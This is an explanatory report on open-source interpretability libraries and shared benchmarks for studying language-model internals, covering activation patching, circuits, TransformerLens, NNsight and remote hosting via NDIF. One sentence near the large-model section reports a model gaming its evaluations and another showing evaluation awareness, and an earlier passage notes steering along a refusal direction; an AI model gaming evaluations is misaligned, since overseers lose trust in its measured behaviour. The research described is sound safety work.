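# Open-source tools and shared tests for interpretability research on large language models

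## What interpretability researchers do with a model, and why they share tools

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and why it produces its outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns its behaviour from data. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules that the trained model follows. Any such rules are contained in billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that most of the field's software supports, try to work back from those numbers to a description that a person can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the branch, contrasts it with behavioural testing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic research requires software that can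 read and change a model's internal numbers while it runs, and agreed ways to check whether the resulting explanations are right.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is enough to illustrate a transformer's parts. Most readers would continue it with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it runs on a laptop.

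The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one (768 numbers, in GPT-2 small). It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each makes two additions. The first comes from attention: 12 attention heads work in parallel, and each moves information to the current position from positions earlier in the text. A head computes how much weight each earlier position gets, and separately what to carry over from there. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the vector at each position without looking at the others. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

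$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector. Layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so a researcher can ask what any single head or MLP contributed to the total.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position (the word "to") into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. For this prompt, only the logits for Mary and John matter much. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task of picking the right name, which they called indirect object identification. They scored it by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's, which here means John's from Mary's. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, a gap at which the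 right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### Reading activations and changing them

An activation is any number or vector that the model computes between the tokens and the logits. Activations differ for each prompt, unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training. To read or change an activation, a researcher uses a hook, which is a small function attached to a named place in the model called a hook point. The function receives the activation whenever the computation reaches that point. It can save a copy, for instance so that the researcher can see which earlier words a head attends to at the end of the apple sentence. It can also return a different value, which the rest of the model uses instead.

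Changing a value inside a model as it runs is called an intervention. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF*. They give Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one MLP to 10. The model then outputs "lie" instead of "truth".

The value 10 is arbitrary, and a model pushed into a state it never normally reaches may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the question. Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement value from another run of the same model. A researcher runs the apple prompt, then a second version in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer is John. The researcher copies one head's output from the second run into the first, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and measures how far the logit difference moves toward John. If it moves a lot, that head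 was carrying information the model uses to choose the name.

The choice of second prompt largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, the benchmark that the apple sentence comes from. If the second prompt had used a random third name, the experiment would have tested how the model picks Mary over a name that isn't in the first prompt, and different heads might have looked important.

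A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe on the residual stream at the word "to" and test whether it can identify which of the two names came first in the sentence. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into hidden layers. The comparison also fits their weakness: a successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

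Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Barez and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which steering along a single direction in the residual stream makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. They caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

### Circuits and features

The obvious way to solve the apple task is to find the names, drop the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues investigated whether GPT-2 small does anything like this. They worked backwards from the logits, patching the paths between heads to see which ones mattered, and found a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads are active at the second "John" and mark it as a repeat. A later group uses that signal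 to turn attention away from John. The last group, the "name mover" heads, acts at the final position, where it attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

That is close to the textbook solution, but the details were more complicated. Some heads make the right answer less likely. Others, called backup name movers, do little until a researcher disables the regular name movers, and then perform the same function.

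Backup heads can make a simple experiment misleading. *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for interpretability experiments, reran part of the analysis and found the three name movers attending to the right name, with average weights of 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460. It then replaced the outputs of all three with their average values, which should have removed the information they carry. The logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. It is more likely that the backup heads compensated than that the name movers do nothing, although this experiment alone can't confirm it.

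Heads are coarse units, and the finer unit that comes to mind first, the single neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in activation space proposed to stand for one concept each. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them, and in the standard version training minimises the average of

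$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients and drives most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The formula doesn't specify concepts, so a person or another model has to look at the texts on which a dictionary entry is active and decide what, if anything, it stands for. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features from GPT-2 small to look for signs of failure on the apple task, where the model gets about a fifth of the prompts wrong in the paper's run.

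### Why ordinary model software was not enough

Mainstream libraries are built to train or run models. When a model is only generating text, it doesn't need an activation after the next layer has used it, so fast software discards it. Interpretability researchers want to read those activations, often from a dozen places in the model at once, and to change some of them while the model is running.

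PyTorch, the framework used for most of this research, has built-in hooks that make this possible. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that researchers relying on these hooks wrote custom ones for each experiment or rebuilt the model with access points in it, and that outside groups struggled to reproduce the work on large models without duplicating the whole environment.

The AI company Anthropic ran into the problem early because it wanted to study its own largest models. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the internal tool the company built for this. According to the paper, PyTorch hooks in a notebook worked well for small models, but there was no obvious way to work like that with a model spread across several machines. With Garcon, a researcher started a server for a chosen model and connected to it from a notebook. The server offered named "probe points" (hook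 points in this report's terms, unrelated to the classifiers above), such as the neurons of the MLP in a given layer. The researcher could send the server a function that saved an activation at one of these points or set it to zero, and Garcon kept track of which machine held which part of the model.

The tool took about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems, and the company came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work. It was useful even for models small enough to run in a notebook, because every model had the same interface and people didn't have to wait for a model to load if its server was already running. Anthropic shared the design with other laboratories in a write-up and invited them to talk, but the implementation depended too heavily on Anthropic's own model code to be of much use elsewhere.

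Neel Nanda, who contributed to that write-up, later left Anthropic to do independent research and no longer had such a tool. Nanda "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", according to a note that accompanies TransformerLens, and wrote the library in response. Excellent software existed for using and training models, but there was very little for examining their internals. TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, gives any user named hook points in GPT-2 and similar models, and its documentation credits Garcon's interface as the inspiration. Nanda also wanted people outside industry laboratories to be able to enter the field, arguing that many important open problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. Anthropic has since released an open-source library for tracing circuits, which two of its research fellows developed.

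### Why the weights have to be open

A hook has to run where the model runs. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet return its output but, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note, not its activations or the gradients that many methods need. Researchers outside these companies therefore need an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, for nearly everything described above.

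A model with open weights is not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. This omission hardly affects patching or steering, which need only the weights, but it matters a good deal to researchers studying why a model learned a particular circuit.

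This restriction keeps outside researchers from studying the strongest models, which are closed. Open models trail them by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved, and on 3 December 2026 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months, a figure from the research group Epoch AI. So outsiders can study models that would have been near the frontier quite recently, but they cannot check whether a mechanism found in one of them also exists in a closed model.

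Outside researchers can study the internals of a closed model only if the company gives them access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models and safeguards in a secure on-site environment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same level of access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot also covers only four selected organisations, so other researchers, such as a graduate student with a new method, still need weights they can download.

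### Sharing tools and sharing tests

A shared library lets two groups run the same experiment, but it doesn't show whose explanation is better. Without a common test, even careful researchers can report very different results, as the apple task shows. Wang and colleagues put GPT-2 small's success rate at 99.3%, Mueller and colleagues at 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* at 79.7%. These figures measure different things; for example, Wang and colleagues only checked whether Mary's score was higher than John's, while Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its answer freely.

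The circuits differ even more. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports a circuit of three heads in the same model, compared with 26 in the original. It looked for the smallest set of heads that, when swapped between two runs, switches the answer reliably enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. The original work traced every group of heads that takes part, including backups and heads that work against the answer. Both numbers can be right, but a new method that finds, say, ten heads can't be called better or worse until someone specifies the prompts, the intervention and the score to use for the comparison.

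An evaluation protocol is a fixed set of tasks, models, metrics and baselines on which people compare methods. Barez and colleagues want such protocols partly because papers tend to report hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines, so a method can look good without outperforming any alternative. Scoring a circuit is a technical problem, but choosing the tasks requires a judgement about what matters. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, calling a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Their benchmark pairs two heavily studied tasks with two that researchers had largely neglected, because they were concerned that methods could become good at only a few familiar cases.

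The apple task is already well known. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends it beyond GPT-2 to LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, described the groups of heads and listed specific ones, but it credited the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI system that appears to find this circuit today may therefore be recalling it from its training data.

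## How libraries read and change a model's internal activations

Interpretability libraries differ mainly in which code they use to run the model. Most open-weight models come with code in `transformers`, a Python library from Hugging Face, which also hosts the weights. Some interpretability tools attach to that code, and others rebuild the model in a form designed for experiments. The choice affects which models researchers can study, how much they have to change an experiment to run it on another model, and which mistakes go unnoticed. The "truth" and "lie" experiment that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B is short enough to follow line by line.

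### One intervention with PyTorch hooks

The experiment changes three neurons in layer 16. Each MLP in this model expands the residual stream's vector into a longer list of numbers, its neuron activations, and then multiplies that list by a matrix named `down_proj` to get back to the original width. A hook on the input to `down_proj` can change three of these activations before the multiplication, so that the MLP adds a different vector to the residual stream.

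In plain PyTorch, with the model loaded and the prompt already cut into tokens, the experiment looks roughly like this:

```python
down = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
chosen = [394, 5490, 8929]

def set_to_ten(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, chosen] = 10

handle = down.register_forward_pre_hook(set_to_ten)
result = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

PyTorch runs `set_to_ten` each time the model is about to use `down_proj`, and passes it that layer's inputs as a tuple (a fixed sequence of values). The tuple's only entry, `args[0]`, is the tensor (a multi-dimensional grid of numbers) that holds the activations. The indices after it select every prompt in the batch, the last token position and the three chosen neurons. The model then finishes its run and outputs "lie".

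The final line detaches the hook. Without it, the hook would keep editing those neurons in every later run, including any run meant as an unedited comparison.

Hooks can reach any module, which is PyTorch's word for a unit such as an MLP or a single matrix, and they need no extra library. However, each access point needs its own function, and the researcher has to carry any saved values out of that function by hand. A hook also runs every time its module does, which isn't always once per prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes one such case in training, where a common memory-saving technique discards activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. The hook then runs twice and can count every activation twice. The paper's own system, Hookbox, skips its hooks during the recomputation.

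Two libraries keep the hooks but take over some of this work. Baukit wraps the hooks in a short block of code that attaches and detaches them. Pyvene is declarative. The researcher describes an intervention as data, specifying the layer, the component and the kind of change, and pyvene attaches hooks that collect or overwrite the activations. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a system for running probes on live models, points out that pyvene's configurations are serialisable, so a researcher can save one to a file. Another group can then load the file instead of working out the intervention from a notebook.

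### TransformerLens: one implementation for every model

To attach a hook, a researcher still needs the module's path, which depends on how the model's programmers structured it. Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp* that the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. An analysis of the apple task written for GPT-2 will therefore fail on Llama at the first line that uses a layer's path.

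TransformerLens 1 and 2 gave activations the same names across models by replacing each model's original code with HookedTransformer, a single implementation of the transformer with hook points built in. To add a new kind of model, a contributor had to map it into that implementation. For any supported model, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` was the residual stream entering the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` was that layer's attention weights. The command `run_with_cache` returned the logits and a dictionary of activations under these names, while `run_with_hooks` ran the model with the researcher's edits.

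This is very convenient, which is probably a large part of why so many people learned the field on TransformerLens. But someone had to rewrite each new architecture for the library. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest pain point of the old versions. When version 2.0 came out, the library supported roughly two dozen model families, and users kept requesting more. Any difference between the rewritten model and the original was also a potential bug. Dumas adds that a rewritten model can't use optimisations specific to one architecture.

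The common form also built in some assumptions about models. TransformerLens's higher-level functions were written for models that output logits over a vocabulary, but a reward model, which developers use in training to grade another model's answers, outputs a score instead. *reward-lens* (2026), an interpretability library for reward models, therefore wraps the Hugging Face versions directly, which required writing the hook code again.

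### NNsight: an experiment written inside the model's run

NNsight keeps the original model and changes how the researcher writes the intervention. The same experiment becomes:

```python
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    down.input[:, -1, chosen] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

Within the `trace` block, the researcher can read or assign to every module's `input` and `output` as if the model had already computed them. Calling `save` keeps a value after the block ends. The researcher doesn't need to define or detach hooks, and can run the same block on a remote server that hosts a much larger model by adding `remote=True`.

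In the version that the 2024 paper describes, NNsight recorded the operations in the block, assembled them into what the paper calls an intervention graph, and ran that graph together with the model only after the block closed.

To see what the graph contains, start with the model on its own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues represent it as a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes, $V$, are values, such as the neuron activations in layer 16. Apply nodes, $A$, are operations, such as multiplying by `down_proj`. Arrows run from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. A researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph of the same type, with its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of arrows join the edit to the model:

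$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in $\mathcal{G}$ are getters, which carry a value from the model to an operation in the edit. The arrows in $\mathcal{S}$ are setters, which carry a value from the edit back to one of the model's operations. In the example, a getter takes the vector of neuron activations that is the input to `down_proj`. The edit sets three of the vector's entries to 10, and a setter passes the altered vector to `down_proj` in place of the original. Saving the model's output is a separate edit, with a getter and no setter.

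An edit is valid only if it creates no loops. For every getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and setter $(v'_k, a_l)$ in the edit, no path of arrows may lead from $a_l$ to $v_i$ or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. Suppose a researcher wants to read the residual stream after layer 20 and write it into layer 5 of the same run. Layer 20's value depends on layer 5, which would now depend on layer 20, so neither could be computed first. The researcher has to use two runs, saving the value from the first and inserting it in the second.

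Because NNsight represented an experiment as a graph, it could store the experiment in a standard text format, put it under version control or send it to another machine. But the researcher's code handled placeholders instead of numbers, so an ordinary `if` statement, for example, couldn't depend on an activation that the model hadn't computed yet.

Version 0.5 changed this. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, the library now copies the block's source code and runs it in a separate thread, alongside the model. When the code reads `down.input`, the thread pauses until the model reaches layer 16, where a PyTorch hook passes the real tensor to the thread. The thread makes its edit, and the model continues once the thread either requests a later value or finishes. The library still uses hooks, but the researcher's code handles actual numbers, and `if` statements behave normally.

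The new design brought a stricter rule about order. nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* gives the example of a block that reads layer 2 and then layer 1. The block contains no loop, and a graph could represent it, but by the time the thread tries to read layer 1, the model has already passed it. This usually causes an error, which the researcher can fix by swapping the lines or by putting the two reads in separate sub-blocks ("invokes"), each with its own thread.

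A mistake in text generation is harder to notice. A researcher can loop over all the tokens a model generates with `tracer.iter[:]`, which has no end point. When the model stops, the loop is still waiting for another token, so NNsight skips any code after the loop in the same block and gives a warning but no error. The program will fail later if the skipped lines defined a new variable, but if they only added a final measurement to an existing list, the list will be missing that measurement. The guide recommends moving those lines to a second invoke or giving the loop a fixed length.

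### Common names on top of the original code

TransformerLens stopped rewriting models in version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face implementation and wraps it in an adapter. Each architecture has its own adapter, which maps the model's parts onto a short list of general components (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and the blocks that contain them), each with the same hook points. Larson reports that the release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. They include LLaVA, which takes images as well as text, and Mamba, which uses a different mechanism in place of attention, although Larson describes the Mamba support as a rough proof of concept.

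The hook names became more regular at the same time. Every component now has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work. HookedTransformer also still works, but the project intends to remove it in its next major version.

Nnterp is a thin layer over NNsight that renames modules according to a list for each architecture. GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`, so a researcher can write `model.layers_output[5]` for either model. The original names remain available. Dumas reports that the renaming works for more than 50 model variants.

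Renaming works well for values that pass between modules. Attention probabilities are harder to access because many implementations compute them inside a function and never return them. To reach them, nnterp must switch the model to a slower form of attention and find the right variable inside Hugging Face's code. Dumas warns that a new release could break this by renaming the variable, and the feature didn't yet work for several models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Renaming was also incomplete in at least one early release of NNsight 0.5, where the activation cache used the original names instead of nnterp's.

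Interpretability tools are now often built on several layers of other tools. *MURANO*, the toolkit used to rerun part of the apple-task analysis, uses nnterp, which uses NNsight, which attaches hooks to models from `transformers`. A researcher using *MURANO* writes very little code, but a change in any of these four packages can alter the result.

### Wrong numbers without an error message

A tool that returns a tensor with the right shape but the wrong values is worse than one that crashes, because the experiment still finishes and produces a plausible graph.

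One cause is a convenience in TransformerLens. HookedTransformer didn't load a model's weights as they were; by default it rewrote them into a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to analyse. The main step involves layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before attention or an MLP uses it. Normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation to give $\hat{x}$, then multiplies by learned gains $\gamma$ and adds learned offsets $\beta$. Next comes a weight matrix $W$ with a bias $b$, so the two steps can merge:

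$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

HookedTransformer computed the two bracketed terms once, when it loaded the model, and used them as the new weights and bias, which is called folding. Folding doesn't change the result of the whole expression, but an activation read between the normalisation and the matrix is $\hat{x}$ instead of the original model's $\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$.

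The other main step is centring. HookedTransformer adjusted the weights so that everything they wrote to the residual stream had a mean of zero. A residual vector of (3, 1, 2) in the original model would be (1, −1, 0) in TransformerLens. This makes no difference to later layers, but only if normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. Llama's version doesn't, so centring its weights would change its predictions. A similar adjustment to the final matrix shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities and any logit difference unchanged.

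So the model makes the same predictions, apart from rounding, and gets the same score on the apple task. But a probe trained on vectors like (3, 1, 2) could give a different answer for (1, −1, 0), and a sparse autoencoder has the same problem. This began to matter in practice with version 3, because TransformerBridge leaves the weights unchanged unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens's migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. If a researcher changes only the loading line in a notebook, it will still run with the same hook names but return different activations. The guide names direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the components that contributed to it, as a method that may depend on the old processing.

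Rewriting the weights also changes how numbers round, which rarely matters except in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for every token and uses only the top few. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change which one runs, and therefore which weights produce the layer's output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for the open model Mixtral at half precision, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible next to a logit difference of 3.5. But a standard deviation can hide a few large errors, and a researcher studying the experts themselves would care most about the tokens where the router switched. The page recommends skipping the weight processing or using higher precision.

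Tools that run the original code avoid most of these problems, but they depend on Hugging Face not changing it. In version 4.54 of `transformers`, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations as a tensor instead of a tuple containing the tensor. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

The change raised no error because `output[0]` is valid Python whether `output` is a tuple or a tensor. Researchers used `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple, but when `output` is already the tensor, the same expression selects the first prompt in the batch. Code that sets `output[0][:]` to zero for a batch of 32 prompts therefore edited all 32 before the update and only the first after it. An average over the first dimension of `output[0]`, previously an average over prompts, became an average over token positions in the first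 prompt. The editing code still works as intended when the batch contains only one prompt, so a quick trial with one prompt would not have revealed the problem.

The same problem has since appeared with GPT-2. NDIF, the research group that maintains *nnsight*, says on its page for version 0.6.2 that GPT-2's layers return tuples, and it includes the `[0]` in its examples. On the page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, NDIF describes the same output as a plain tensor and leaves out the index. Anyone who copies an old example into a new installation can get the one-prompt bug.

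Interpretability libraries also have bugs. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) records that NNsight 0.5.14 fixed a bug that overwrote prompts' attention masks when the library processed several prompts together. A mask marks the positions a model should ignore, such as the padding that makes short prompts as long as the longest one. With the wrong mask, a short prompt's activations could depend on which other prompts were in the batch.

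### What the validation suites can catch

TransformerLens 3.0 came with a test suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model it wraps. The results appear in a public table of supported models. The comparison is a good test of whether the bridge has damaged the model, but a much weaker test of whether the hook points have the right names, because a hook point that nobody is using has no effect on the output. The outputs can therefore match even when a name is attached to the wrong place.

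A separate test checks the shape of the tensor at each hook point. It would detect a tuple in place of a tensor, but many different quantities in a transformer have the same shape. The documentation contains an example of how that could cause trouble. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice. One entry describes it as the residual stream after attention, and the other matches it to the old name for the attention layer's own output. In the notation of the residual stream formula, the two quantities are

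$$h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Attn}_\ell$$

Patching the residual stream replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position, while patching an attention layer's output replaces only that layer's contribution. Both activations have the same shape, so a shape test can't show which one a hook captures. In GPT-2, a researcher can check by taking the stream leaving a block and subtracting the stream that entered it and the MLP's output. If the hook captures the attention output, the remainder should equal the value at the hook.

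Nnterp runs its tests on the user's machine each time it loads a model. It checks that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities add up to 1, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. According to Dumas, these checks caught the 4.54 change on the first day. This is a strong argument for testing at load time, because tests that run only when developers publish a new version can't account for what the user will install alongside it. Dumas also says that the tests are sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness, and that they could miss subtle errors in identifying modules. For example, an intervention on the wrong module will usually change the output too, and so pass the intervention test.

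circuit-tracer, the circuit-tracing library that Anthropic released, can run on either TransformerLens or NNsight, and its developers have added tests that compare the two. Because the two libraries reach the model by different routes, a disagreement would reveal a mistake that neither one's own tests might find. A fault in something they share would still go unnoticed.

A researcher can do some of this checking without a suite. One easy test is to read an activation, write it back unchanged and confirm that the output stays the same. Another is to reproduce a known result, such as GPT-2 small's logit difference of about 3.5 on the apple task. But that number is the same with and without centring, so matching it is no evidence that the activations are in the form a probe expects.

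### Exactness, common names, flexibility and upkeep

Running a model's original code seems the better default for most new work. Claims about Llama should come from the Llama that other people download, and wrapping the original code avoids the need to show that a copy is faithful. More work had gone into TransformerLens's reimplementations than into any other project's, but it has switched to running the original code. Existing research on GPT-2 is a partial exception, since much of it used HookedTransformer's processed weights, and replications should use them too.

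The switch made the maintenance work for each architecture far smaller but did not remove it. A rewritten model is isolated from changes in `transformers`. The 4.54 update, for example, could not affect HookedTransformer's layers, because HookedTransformer doesn't run Hugging Face's layers. An adapter or a list of names, however, has to keep up with a library that changes constantly. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) shows `transformers` at version 5.22.2 by 6 November. Larson has begun building a tool that would have Anthropic's Claude write the first draft of an adapter. Someone still has to keep each adapter or list up to date, and if nobody does, it may fail silently.

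Common names also limit what a tool can do. NNsight on its own works with any PyTorch model, including ones that aren't language models, because it doesn't depend on the model's structure. Nnterp and TransformerBridge need a description of where the attention and MLP are, so they can't support a model with an unusual design until someone writes one. Even then, the shared interface covers only the parts that models have in common. Nnterp's first version gave no direct access to the neurons inside an MLP, so a researcher repeating the "lie" experiment would have had to go back to NNsight and the name `down_proj`. TransformerBridge launched without HookedTransformer's options for splitting a model across several graphics processors or loading only its first few layers.

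Researchers can mix these approaches, using common names to compare ten models and the original names to study a detail in one of them. With either approach, the code alone is not a complete record of the experiment. The line `output[0][:] = 0` performs a different intervention in different versions of `transformers`, and the values in `blocks.0.hook_in` depend on how the weights were processed, so a paper needs to report both the `transformers` version and the weight processing.

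## Running interpretability tools on very large models

Most published interpretability research uses models that fit on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure how far this research lags behind the models available. They took the 411 entries in the bibliography of one interpretability survey and excluded those from before 2019, those without model experiments, and those that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. They then looked up the score of the largest model in each paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%.

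The gap in size also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures depend on one survey's choice of papers, and the scores date from September 2024. Models with no recorded result, usually older BERT-type models, have estimated scores based on models of similar size. The 40% threshold is also outdated. Llama-3.1-8B scores well above it, so the same count today would probably show a big improvement even if most researchers still used models of that size.

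Nobody seems to have repeated the count, although the field has changed a lot. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. At least some recent work still uses only small models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies why models miscount letters, used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters because they made experiments more manageable.

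Small models are often the right place to develop a method, but some behaviours may not occur in them. The vLLM-Lens developers, whose tool is described below, cite 2026 research that found GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) gaming its evaluations and Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) showing awareness of being evaluated, but did not find these behaviours in smaller models.

Very large models are hard to study partly because of the memory they need. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 530-billion-parameter model take up about 1 TB, and an H100 GPU holds 80 GB. Researchers who can't run such a model themselves can use a copy that someone else hosts. Those who do have the GPUs still need fast enough software, so they have begun adding hooks to the programs that companies use to serve models to customers.

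### Borrowing a model that is already running

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs. When a researcher adds `remote=True` to an NNsight trace, their computer needs only a skeleton of the model, with the shapes of its tensors but no weights. The computer sends the experiment to NDIF, where a front-end server queues the request and then passes it to the service for the chosen model.

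A very large model is split across many GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights called a shard. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the GPU with the first shard receives the experiment and sends all of it to the other GPUs, and they run the model together. If the experiment needs an activation that is split across GPUs, NDIF gathers the parts into one tensor, applies the researcher's edit and splits the result again. The researcher's code can therefore treat the activation as if it came from a single GPU. When the run ends, the GPU with the first shard puts the saved values in a store, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

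Several people can share one copy of a model because no experiment changes it permanently. NNsight's edits last for one run, and researchers who want to work with the parameters get a separate copy of them. In the 2024 version, experiments ran one at a time, without reloading the model between them. The planned next step was to combine several users' experiments in one run and give each its own slice of the batch.

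Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, needed a separate copy of the model for each user because researchers could send it arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented the intervention graph as the safer alternative because a server can inspect its list of operations before running them. NNsight has since replaced the graph with the researcher's source code, which weakens that argument because the server now has to restrict what the code can do, and this is harder than checking a list.

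Sharing a loaded model saves the most time at the start of an experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 prompts from the apple task, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a machine reserved for one researcher, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, whereas NDIF already had the models in memory. Running the experiment remotely added a roughly constant delay but was faster overall for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

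The time also depends on what the researcher asks NDIF to send back. A logit difference is one number per prompt, and NDIF can compute it on the server. Activations are much larger. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, so saving the stream after every layer takes about 1.3 MB per token at two bytes per number. For 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens, that comes to 131 GB, which would take 36 minutes to download at 60 MB/s, the speed in one of the paper's tests.

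According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service now runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with H200 and A40 GPU nodes. It is free for education and research, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. They can also run experiments in a browser application called Workbench. Early testers could use Llama 3.1 405B, while the remote example in NDIF's current quick-start guide uses Llama 3.1 8B.

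### The European pilot

NDIF's server software is public, so other institutions can run their own version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. For about six weeks in May and June 2025, 16 researchers from seven European countries used a server with eight A6000 GPUs, each with 48 GB of memory.

The server could not put two models on the same GPU. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B used five GPUs, the 8-billion-parameter version used two, and GPT-2 small used the last one. GPT-2 small's weights need less than 1 GB, so nearly all of that GPU's memory was idle and no other model could use it.

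Requests peaked at over 700 in a day, and the system handled most of them. Models that spanned several GPUs sometimes crashed, and some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. About half the respondents estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, and another third estimated 30–50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and the published percentages are consistent with only six respondents.

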